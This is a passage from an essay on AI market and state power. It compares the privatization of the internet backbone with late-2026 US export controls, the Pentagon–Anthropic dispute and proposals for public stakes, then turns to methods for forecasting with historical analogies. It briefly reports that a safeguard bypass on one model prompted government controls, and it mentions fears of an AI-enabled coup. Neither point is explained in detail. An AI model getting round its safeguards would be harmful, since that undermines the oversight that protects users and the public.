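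The big carriers avoided the congestion by connecting to one another privately, without charge. In 1997 UUNET announced that it would stop exchanging traffic for free with much smaller networks. It could also charge about twice as much as smaller backbones, partly because its customers got better service. Level 3, a well-funded newcomer, struggled to reach agreements with the established carriers. Regulators did more than the NSF's design did to stop the carriers from merging further. They made MCI sell its internet business before it merged with WorldCom in 1998, and European regulators opposed WorldCom's attempt to buy Sprint two years later.

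Mitchell Kapor, who chaired the commercial exchange, had warned in 1991 that the market would need connection rules. He suggested that the NSF could put them in its contracts, a regulator could impose them, or the carriers could sign a binding agreement. None of this happened. The history is therefore better evidence about privatization without connection rules than about private ownership in general.

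Greenstein judged that the NSF "got it right, but they also got quite lucky" in an article that Kesan and Shah cite. They reply that he was looking at companies that sold access to the public, not the backbones those companies depended on. That explains much of the dispute, but the access market was also more concentrated than its thousands of firms suggest. Around 2000, the six largest services had 73% of the online audience, and AOL owned two of them.

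One contractor had run the NSFNET backbone, so the shift to five carriers increased the number of large operators. If the five had split 80% of the market equally, they would have added 5 × 16² = 1,280 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, far below a monopoly's 10,000. But the NSF could have told its contractor whom to connect and on what terms, and after 1995 no agency was telling the private carriers either.

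The dominance of the five leading backbone carriers was less secure than Kesan and Shah feared. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and in 2003 Level 3 bought the network of Genuity, one of the five. The companies that later dominated search, online shopping and social networking were not backbone carriers. The way the government privatized the backbone helps explain why a few carriers led in 2000, but it does much less to explain the power of Google or Facebook.

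### The agencies that stayed

The government kept its access to people's communications after privatization. In 1994, while the NSF was preparing to close its backbone, Congress required telephone companies to make their networks ready for lawful wiretaps. Regulators extended that duty to broadband providers in 2005. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had equipment in one of the company's San Francisco buildings that copied internet traffic. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA also collected data from Google, Facebook and other internet companies.

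Private ownership was therefore compatible with extensive state surveillance. Concentration probably made this surveillance easier, because an agency could reach much of the world's communications through a few companies.

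## How governments moved into AI

The US government built up the early internet and then left it to private companies. With frontier AI, the order appears to be reversed, as private companies built the leading models and governments have since begun to restrict, buy and promote them. If so, the internet may be a poor guide to AI, because online companies consolidated after the government had reduced its role. Governments that are now getting involved in AI could break up its leading firms, protect them or take them over.

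State involvement covers several different things, though. A government can pay for a technology, buy it, regulate the people who sell it, decide who gets access to it, or own part of the industry. For the US government, the two histories compare like this:

| Role | Internet before 1995 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Paid for much of the research network | Pays a tiny share of what companies spend |
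| Purchasing | The main buyer of backbone service | One customer among many |
| Control of access | Decided what traffic its backbone could carry | Licenses chip exports, and briefly froze two models |
| Regulation | Few rules for private providers | No general licensing law for models |
| Ownership | No national cable system | About a tenth of Intel, but no leading AI developer |

The histories of the internet and AI differ most in funding and purchasing. Ownership was much the same, because companies owned the internet's long-distance lines even when those lines carried NSFNET, the government's research network.

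### Public money came first in AI too

Frontier AI models began in private firms, but they build on earlier research that governments funded. The US Navy's research office paid for the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958. ARPA, the agency behind ARPANET, supported the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford in the 1960s. The US Air Force later funded early work on reinforcement learning. Governments also helped start the chip industry. Taiwan's government put up about half of TSMC's founding capital in 1987.

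Companies took over the spending on AI when the systems became expensive. The four biggest spenders' capital budgets for 2026 total thousands of times what NSFNET cost the federal government. For both the internet and AI, public money funded research that few investors would have backed, and companies invested once there was something to sell. Unlike with the internet, the state has tightened its control over AI since companies took over the spending.

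### Export controls, from chips to models

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's military. The US government was therefore already controlling one layer of AI when ChatGPT came out 54 days later, before most people had used a chatbot.

Successive administrations have tightened and loosened these controls. The Biden administration closed gaps in 2023 and in January 2025 issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. On 31 May 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a company whose ultimate parent is in China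 needs a licence wherever it operates. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports a dispute over whether Chinese firms could have bought chips without a licence in the previous 18 months.

A Chinese company could still rent chips in another country. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that concern about this grew after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. On 16 November BIS issued a rule to restrict such rentals. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

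BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals roughly 750 H100s, the same figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

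That installation is small by frontier standards but still useful. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on chips about as fast at arithmetic as the H100. A company with 750 of them could repeat the run in about five months. It could also run Kimi K3 for its customers. The rule is therefore much better suited to keeping Chinese developers from multi-billion-dollar training runs than to keeping them from building models that trail the frontier.

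In June 2026 the department first used export law on AI models in a major case. On 12 June it imposed controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had to suspend use by all foreign nationals, including those it employed, and turned off customers' access to both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

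The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again from 28 June and lifted the controls on both models two days later. The Indian Express reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious use. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI delayed the wider release but objected to making such approval normal practice.

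The episode lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence of lasting control. But it shows that the government could stop a leading developer from selling its best products without owning any of the company or passing a new law. Companies can also prompt the government to use such a power against one another. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, but it also develops its own models.

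### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use its position as a customer to influence a developer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for anything lawful.

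On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Two courts then reached different results under two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law used to justify it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called the designation unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case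 covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

The second ruling leaves other parts of the federal government free to use Claude, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out. The ruling may not be final. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

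The contract's whole value was only about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue as of mid-2026. The order to contractors was a larger threat, because a company that wants both Pentagon work and Claude has to keep the two separate. Competition among developers also gave the Pentagon more leverage, since a buyer with only one capable supplier could not easily expel that supplier.

### Promotion and part-ownership

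On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But a president can't appropriate money by executive order, and the mission relies on companies as partners.

The US government became a shareholder in the chip layer in August 2025, when it took about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of that was grant money it had already promised. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, the stake came without a board seat, so the government shares in any gains but has little formal say in running the company.

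Both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have expressed interest in public stakes in AI developers, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes Sam Altman's proposal that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to public funds. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, its 5% would be worth $70 billion, nearly eight times what the government put into Intel. Trump said "I might" when asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

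The main new rules in Washington are voluntary. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others signed an agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

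On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States ahead. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and that they have 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the government's role should be. The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. Until then, the force is better evidence that the government is interested in AI than that it will adopt any particular policy.

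### Europe and China

The European Union relies mostly on regulation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $25 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $750 million. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

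China combines regulation with public investment. Since August 2023, its developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. In May 2024, the Chinese state and its banks set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. A smaller fund for AI companies followed in January 2025. The chip fund is more than five times the American government's stake in Intel, but it equals only about a month of the four big American companies' planned capital spending for 2026.

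A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China describes open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, "backed by state policy and capital" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees' Republican chairmen had already taken a hard line on China. State support does not prove that Beijing planned each release, and Chinese developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish weights.

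American officials have discussed limiting Chinese AI models since at least 2025, when the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The listing would have made their technology subject to a licence requirement. In September 2026, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

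On 20 November the two chairmen went further and recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their investigators had found that Cursor built its leading coding model on one of Moonshot's models, and that DoorDash and Airbnb also used Chinese models.

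The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese developers, although a Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian systems.

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one is about "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one about AI. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according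 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this limits who may build a model, but if the dialogue led both governments to require tests before release, they would become gatekeepers for most of the world's leading developers.

### Why governments paid attention sooner

AI's military value has been much easier to see than that of a research network. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to an intelligence agency as soon as it works, and officials can measure that ability before the model goes on sale.

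AI also depends on hardware that governments can restrict. Anyone could copy the web's software onto an ordinary computer, so governments had no scarce part to withhold. AI developers need advanced chips, whose production depends on TSMC and ASML, so a few governments acting together can limit the supply. Concentration in the chip layer is therefore one cause of state control, as well as something that state control might affect.

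Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. An inspector can find such a site from its power connection or satellite pictures. Once training ends, though, the model is a file that fits on a few disks, and controlling chips and buildings gives a government much less power over copies that are already public.

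American officials had also learned from their experience with Chinese network equipment. The chairmen compare Chinese models with the products of Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying those products because they were cheap and worked, even after Congress was warned about them in 2012, and removing them later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is imperfect, since an American company can run a Chinese model on its own machines and nobody in China can switch it off. But the experience with Huawei and ZTE helps explain why Congress acted within a few years of the first popular Chinese models.

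### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He thought no start-up could protect the secrets of such a system from foreign spies or should be trusted with its military uses.

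He expected the leading developers to merge their efforts, voluntarily or not, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. He didn't predict formal nationalisation, and thought the government might work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027.

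He was right that the government would come to treat AI as a matter of national security. In 2026 it froze two models on national security grounds and put its intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. But the way AI development is organized looks very different from his forecast. Several developers still compete, investors and customers pay for the computing, and the Genesis Mission has little in common with the Manhattan Project, although Trump's order compares the two. The Pentagon also pushed out one of the leading developers, whereas he would have expected the government to work more closely with it.

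His forecast could still come true, since its deadline hasn't passed, but the events of 2026 weaken one of its premises. If officials can use licences and contracts to get early access to models, security commitments and a say over releases, they have less reason to pay for a project of their own. A serious attack or the theft of a model's weights might still persuade them to start one, and the lighter controls would then look like a first step towards it.

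### Which way state involvement pushes

State involvement can help the largest AI companies even when nobody intends it to, because legal work, security clearances and secure buildings are mostly fixed costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes about 0.03% of revenue at a company with $65 billion in revenue, but 20% at a start-up with $100 million.

The November chip rule gives American companies a more specific advantage in cloud computing. It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The exemption makes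 it easier for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already lead the cloud market, to grow in those countries.

Government approval of customers can also shift competition at the application layer, because the companies that officials allow to use a restricted model first get a head start on their rivals. A few months' exclusive use could be worth a great deal in a business such as cybersecurity. The Indian Express quotes Altman's objection to officials picking customers, but no argument from him about market share.

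Excluding foreign models would reduce the number of sellers. Suppose four American developers each have 15% of a market and four Chinese developers each have 10%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 4 × 15² + 4 × 10² = 1,300. If the government bans the Chinese models and their customers divide equally among the American developers, the index rises to 4 × 25² = 2,500. The chairmen's proposal is narrower than a ban, and they also want a stronger American alternative. But they concede that no American open model competes on price and performance, so banning Chinese models before one does would leave buyers with less choice.

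Punishing a developer can have the same effect. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that its ruling lets an administration punish "any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Companies that feared this might compete partly on loyalty to the government. Developers with political connections would then be safest from punishment, and newcomers usually lack those connections.

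Other government actions add competitors. Antitrust regulators can block mergers and stop a cloud company from favouring its own models. But the FTC's chairman now also sits on a task force whose purpose is American leadership, and a lawsuit against one of the country's leading AI companies could look like an obstacle to that goal.

Public computing lowers the cost of entry for people who can't raise billions. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers access to computing and data, and the European Union plans several "AI gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each gigafactory would have much less capacity than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The gigafactories could increase competition among model developers by supporting those who build smaller or more specialised models, but they would probably also strengthen Nvidia, the leader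 in chips, by sending it more money.

Regulators can limit the burden on newcomers too. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and exempts most smaller open models from some of the paperwork. Such a threshold burdens the leaders more than small entrants, at least until computing becomes cheap enough that ordinary models exceed it.

Rivalry between countries may add more AI developers than anything else, because governments can fund national suppliers that investors would reject. American export controls are meant to hold Chinese developers back, but they have also given those developers a reason to buy chips from Huawei, as Z.ai reportedly did for GLM-5. If Huawei catches up, the controls will have helped create a second major supplier of chips, the most concentrated layer of AI. Chinese buyers would have a domestic option, but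 it could take years for Huawei to make enough chips to sell many abroad.

### Many companies under one government

Adding companies doesn't necessarily spread power if the same government can stop all of them. Take a foreign customer that can buy from n developers in one country. Let p be the chance that any one developer cuts it off for its own reasons in a given year, and q the chance that the country's government orders all of them to do so. If these decisions are independent, the chance of losing every supplier is

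q + (1 − q)pⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that p and q are both 10%. A customer that buys from one developer then faces a 19% risk. Buying from four developers reduces the risk to about 10%, and buying from a hundred would barely reduce it further, because the government's decision affects them all. Buying from four developers in each of two countries whose governments decide independently would reduce it to about 1%. A customer that had already downloaded an open model would face less risk than the formula gives.

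Power can therefore become more concentrated in a state while the market becomes less concentrated among firms, and market shares would not show the change. A government could gain this power by licensing a dozen rival firms, regulating a monopoly, or owning a single national project. Fears of an AI-enabled coup are mostly about this kind of concentration.

If one company led every market and no government could restrain it, power would be concentrated in that company. A state strong enough to prevent that might also be strong enough to use the company for its own purposes, so moving control from companies to officials does not necessarily disperse it.

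How much power the state gains also depends on whether its agencies and courts can refuse one another. In 2026 the American government was divided over Anthropic. The Pentagon expelled the company's products while the Commerce Department was negotiating their release, and former officials noted in their filing that the Pentagon remained interested in Mythos. One court ruled against the Pentagon, and a judge dissented in the other. A country could have just as many AI companies but far fewer people able to refuse its leader if that leader alone controlled the ministries, the courts and the developers' licences.

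## How to choose and weigh historical comparisons

Railways, chips, airlines and the internet suggest different futures for AI, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each. Philosophers have developed some tests for reasoning by analogy, and psychologists have studied the mistakes people make with it.

### When a shared feature counts as evidence

In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a system of relations that two things share, whether or not they look alike. A railway can therefore be a serious comparison for a chatbot. An argument from analogy uses known similarities between two things to conclude that a further feature of one is probably shared by the other.

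The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to check such arguments in 1966. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, a table that someone might draw up to decide whether people live on the moon:

| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical |
| Atmosphere | No atmosphere |
| Humans | ? |

Mary Hesse called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the features nobody has yet compared the neutral analogy. She also required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. For example, the Earth and the Moon are both spherical, but the Moon has no air. Having air explains much more about why people live on Earth than being spherical does, so this difference outweighs the similarity when judging whether people could live on the Moon.

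The same kind of table for social networks and AI models might look like this:

| Feature | Social networks | AI models in late 2026 | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average costs fall as a firm grows | Yes | Yes, but less steeply | Positive |
| Strong network effects | Yes | No | Negative |
| Leaving is costly | Yes | Mixed evidence | Neutral |
| Regulators let the leader buy its rivals | Yes | Not yet known | Neutral |
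| A few firms dominate for many years | Yes | Not yet known | Neutral (the forecast) |

Hesse would reject an analogy if the new case lacked a cause that was essential to the outcome in the old one. Network effects explain much of Facebook's dominance, and AI models lack comparable ones, so by her standard Facebook is poor evidence about AI models. Training costs could still leave only one or two suppliers of models, but that would need separate evidence. The analogy would be stronger for cloud computing, since the same three firms lead and their customers face similar costs of leaving.

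More similarity doesn't always make an analogy stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today, so it resembled Antarctica less. But it was probably more hospitable then, because cold makes life harder.

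A closed AI industry is less like the internet, which was more open. We can't tell whether that difference makes concentration more or less likely in AI without knowing whether openness slowed the internet's consolidation or contributed to it.

Hesse's causal rule is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but they went together reliably, and his prediction was right. Forecasters could reason about industries this way if they had many cases in which the same features and outcome appeared together, but the internet is only one case.

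Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed that it did. Economists can't run a trial like that on an industry, so they may be tempted to treat the analogy itself as confirmation.

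### From one case to a class of cases

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguish singular information, which is about the case at hand (such as a new novel's author and plot), from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out (such as the usual sales of novels). They found that people, including experts, rely mostly on singular information, even when they have little of it.

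Their remedy, now known as reference-class forecasting, begins by choosing a class of past cases and finding out how their outcomes varied. The forecaster then makes an ordinary estimate and moves it towards the class average. The less predictable the outcome, the further the estimate should move. One way to write this is

forecast = average + r × (own estimate − average)

where r runs from 0 (no ability to predict) to 1 (perfect prediction). Suppose a forecaster who has studied AI closely expects the four largest developers to hold 95% of the market, while the four largest firms in comparable industries held 60% on average. With r at 0.3, the forecast becomes 60 + 0.3 × 35, or about 71%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure when they wrote.

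They also suggest changing the question when cases look too different to compare. The development costs of two unrelated products may have little in common, but we can still compare the percentage by which each went over budget. For AI, "Who will control it?" has no obvious reference class, but "What share of sales did the largest firm have 20 years after the first mass-market product?" can be asked about telephones, search engines and airlines.

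The internet is one member of such a class, and one case says little about the rest. Someone who starts with no idea how often open, cheap-to-enter networks become concentrated, and considers every frequency from 0 to 100% equally likely, can use the rule of succession. After k concentrated cases out of n, the estimated chance that the next one concentrates is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One concentrated case raises the estimate of how often markets become concentrated from 50% to 67%, with a 95% range of 16% to 99%. Counting search, social networking, online shopping and hosting as four separate cases would raise the estimate to 83%. That would overstate the evidence, because these markets developed in the same years, largely under the same regulators, and some of the same companies lead several of them.

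How concentrated the internet looks also depends on the layer and the date. Thousands of companies sold access in 1998, while five carriers held most of the backbone in 2000. Search became far more concentrated after 1999, but social media still has several large services. A forecaster who treats "what happened to the internet" as a single outcome has usually chosen one layer and date without saying so.

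### One case, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes, so choosing a larger class doesn't solve the problem. Kahneman and Tversky's example is a new book, which a publisher could compare with books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardback novels in general. A broader class gives more data, but from less similar cases.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is easiest to see when probability is defined as a frequency, since the frequency depends on which cases are counted. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it also affects other accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, if they are to give real guidance. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic idea. On that view, an event has a probability only relative to a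 class. He accepts that this leaves the practical problem of which class to use.

AI models, like advanced chips, are products whose leading makers must keep spending more, and that class suggests very few suppliers. They are also services that rivals can imitate and customers can leave, as with airlines, which suggests more suppliers and low profits. Both descriptions are accurate, so a forecaster should name the class they are using and check whether another reasonable class gives a very different answer. If it does, the forecast should include the disagreement.

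### What analogies do in policy

People usually compare AI to the internet because the internet comes to mind easily, not because they have weighed it against other comparisons. It is recent, most adults remember it, and many of the people now writing about AI worked on it or regulated it. Psychologists call this way of judging the availability heuristic. It affects decisions outside technology too. The Rockefeller Foundation recalls that President Johnson's advisers drew on past crises when they argued about Vietnam in 1965, and sums up the choice as "more like Munich or more like Korea?"

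Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, reviewed how analogies influence technology policy and collected 55 for AI. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its unintended effects. His list includes AI as a tool of concentrated power and AI as a tool of empowerment. The concentrated power he describes is social control through surveillance and profiling, so an analogy about concentration may not be about market share.

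Maas finds that analogies can influence a technology from its invention to its treatment in court. An analogy may lead investors to back a product, researchers to study some risks and miss others, and officials to apply familiar rules. For example, calling the internet a "web" makes it sound like something that grew by itself and that nobody could regulate, while "information superhighway" makes it sound like federal infrastructure. The US military called it "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land and sea, which helped justify creating a Cyber Command.

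The comparison courts choose could determine whether AI developers are liable for their chatbots' mistakes. American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. Developers might get some of that protection if courts treat chatbots like search engines, but they might not if courts treat a chatbot's answers as the developer's own content.

The effect of a metaphor can be modest. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus gave more support to public-health measures, but most still preferred law and order. His own catalogue of the analogies people use can't show how many policies would have been different without them. Research on AI metaphors has grown rapidly since his review, according to Making Science Public (2025).

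Maas thinks an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That standard is reasonable for analogies used to choose a law, but too lenient for those used to make a forecast, because a forecast can be wrong. Forecasters can still follow his advice to ask which features a comparison hides and what another comparison would have shown.

### Six differences from earlier booms

Listing differences is a good way to find hidden features, but it isn't enough to make a forecast. In *Why AI Is Unlike Previous Tech Booms* (Project Syndicate, January 2026), the economist Dambisa Moyo named six differences between AI and earlier technology booms. The table adds the direction in which each difference seems to push the market for models.

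| Difference | Likely effect on concentration |
|---|---|
| AI needs far more capital, and the need doesn't fade | More |
| Each query costs money to answer | Less |
| Network effects are weak and users switch easily | Less |
| AI companies compete in every industry at once | Less, at least early on |
| Political influence matters as much as market power | More |
| The market is less likely to have a single winner | This is the outcome |

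Facebook raised only $500,000 in its first funding round, as Moyo points out in the Taipei Times, and it could build on free software. She expects the cost of AI to favour companies with large cash flows, and politics to favour those that can influence regulation and survive bad publicity.

The sixth difference is a conclusion drawn from the other five, so counting it as separate evidence would count the same reasons twice. Of those five, three push towards less concentration and two towards more, but this tally doesn't show which way AI will go, because the need for capital could outweigh everything else. The fourth and sixth differences are also in some tension, because Moyo says AI companies can't grow up in protected niches as Facebook and LinkedIn did, yet she expects several winners that each control a niche.

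She allows for one large exception. A company whose AI kept improving itself might build a lead that nobody could overcome. Overall, she compares AI with the capital-intensive industries of the mid-twentieth century. She is advising investors, who care more about which companies will make money than how many there will be.

### A procedure, with a worked example

A forecaster can combine these ideas in four steps:

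1. Name the layer, the outcome and the date. Nobody can check "AI will be concentrated", but anyone with the sales figures could check "one developer will take more than half of worldwide spending on access to general-purpose models in 2035".
2. List the features that caused or prevented concentration in past industries, before deciding which of them AI has. This makes it harder to pick features that give the desired answer.
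3. Match the past industries against AI at the chosen layer, and include some that stayed competitive.
4. Give a range, by changing the weights and matches that reasonable people dispute.

The next table applies this to the largest developer's share of the model market in 2035. It assumes that AI models have all four features. The weights, the matches and the market shares are made up for illustration.

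| Industry | Staying ahead costs ever more (weight 4) | Weak network effects (3) | Followers catch up cheaply (2) | Customers switch easily (1) | Match with AI | Largest firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social networks | No | No | Yes | No | 2 | 80% |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | No | No | 7 | 70% |
| Mobile networks | No | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 40% |
| Airlines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 | 20% |

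An industry's score is the sum of the weights for the features it shares with AI. Advanced chips score highest, with 4 + 3 = 7, so a forecaster who relies on the closest match would predict a share of 70%. If customers turn out to be happy with last year's models, the forecaster might cut the weight on the rising cost of staying ahead from 4 to 2. Chips would then score 5, airlines would become the closest match with 6, and the forecast would drop to 20%.

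Averaging the industries' shares, with each one weighted by its match, gives a steadier answer:

(2 × 80 + 7 × 70 + 4 × 40 + 6 × 20) / 19 ≈ 49%

With the lower weight, the average is 46%. The average's stability is slightly misleading, because none of the four industries ended up near 49%. A better forecast from this table would be a range of 20% to 70%, with an explanation that the range is wide because it is unclear how much customers will pay for the best model.

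The matches can change as well as the weights. If agents have made it hard for businesses to change supplier by 2035, AI will no longer have the fourth feature. Chips will then score 8 and airlines 5, and chips will remain the closest match even with the lower weight on the cost of staying ahead.

The table also assumes that each feature matters equally in every industry and acts separately from the others, and both assumptions may be wrong. For example, how cheaply competitors can copy a product may hardly matter in a market with strong network effects, because users won't move to the copy. The table is mainly useful for helping people who disagree see which entry they disagree about.

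### Whether to model AI directly

Some people would rather drop the analogies and model the AI industry from its own costs, prices and customers. A model has to fit the data and make predictions that people can check, whereas an analogy only requires two cases that look similar enough. The history of physics gives this view some support. In the nineteenth century, physicists compared atoms with tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for patterns like musical harmonics. The comparison guided research for years, until quantum theory explained the light differently.

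A model also depends on judgement. Kahneman and Tversky point out that someone has to choose its variables, decide how strongly each one acts, and set the starting values. For an industry only a few years old, modellers base many of those choices on older industries. For example, the assumption that developers keep raising their research budgets as the market grows comes from Sutton's work on food and drink companies, and the assumption of a price war followed by mergers comes from the history of railways or the early web.

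Borrowing assumptions from past industries in this way is still an improvement, because forecasters can see each assumption and replace it when new evidence arrives. Demirer and colleagues have already measured how customers respond when hosts charge different prices for the same AI model, so forecasters no longer need to guess this from airlines. Nobody can yet measure how AI companies will behave after 20 years or how regulators will treat them after a crash, so most of the evidence on those questions comes from past industries.

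Economists can also use history to test a model of market concentration. They could give it the costs, prices and switching rates of search engines in 1999 and see whether it predicts that one company would dominate, then do the same for airlines in 1978. No single airline came to dominate, so a model that predicted a monopoly in both cases would be a poor guide to AI, even if its author had measured the cost of chips carefully.
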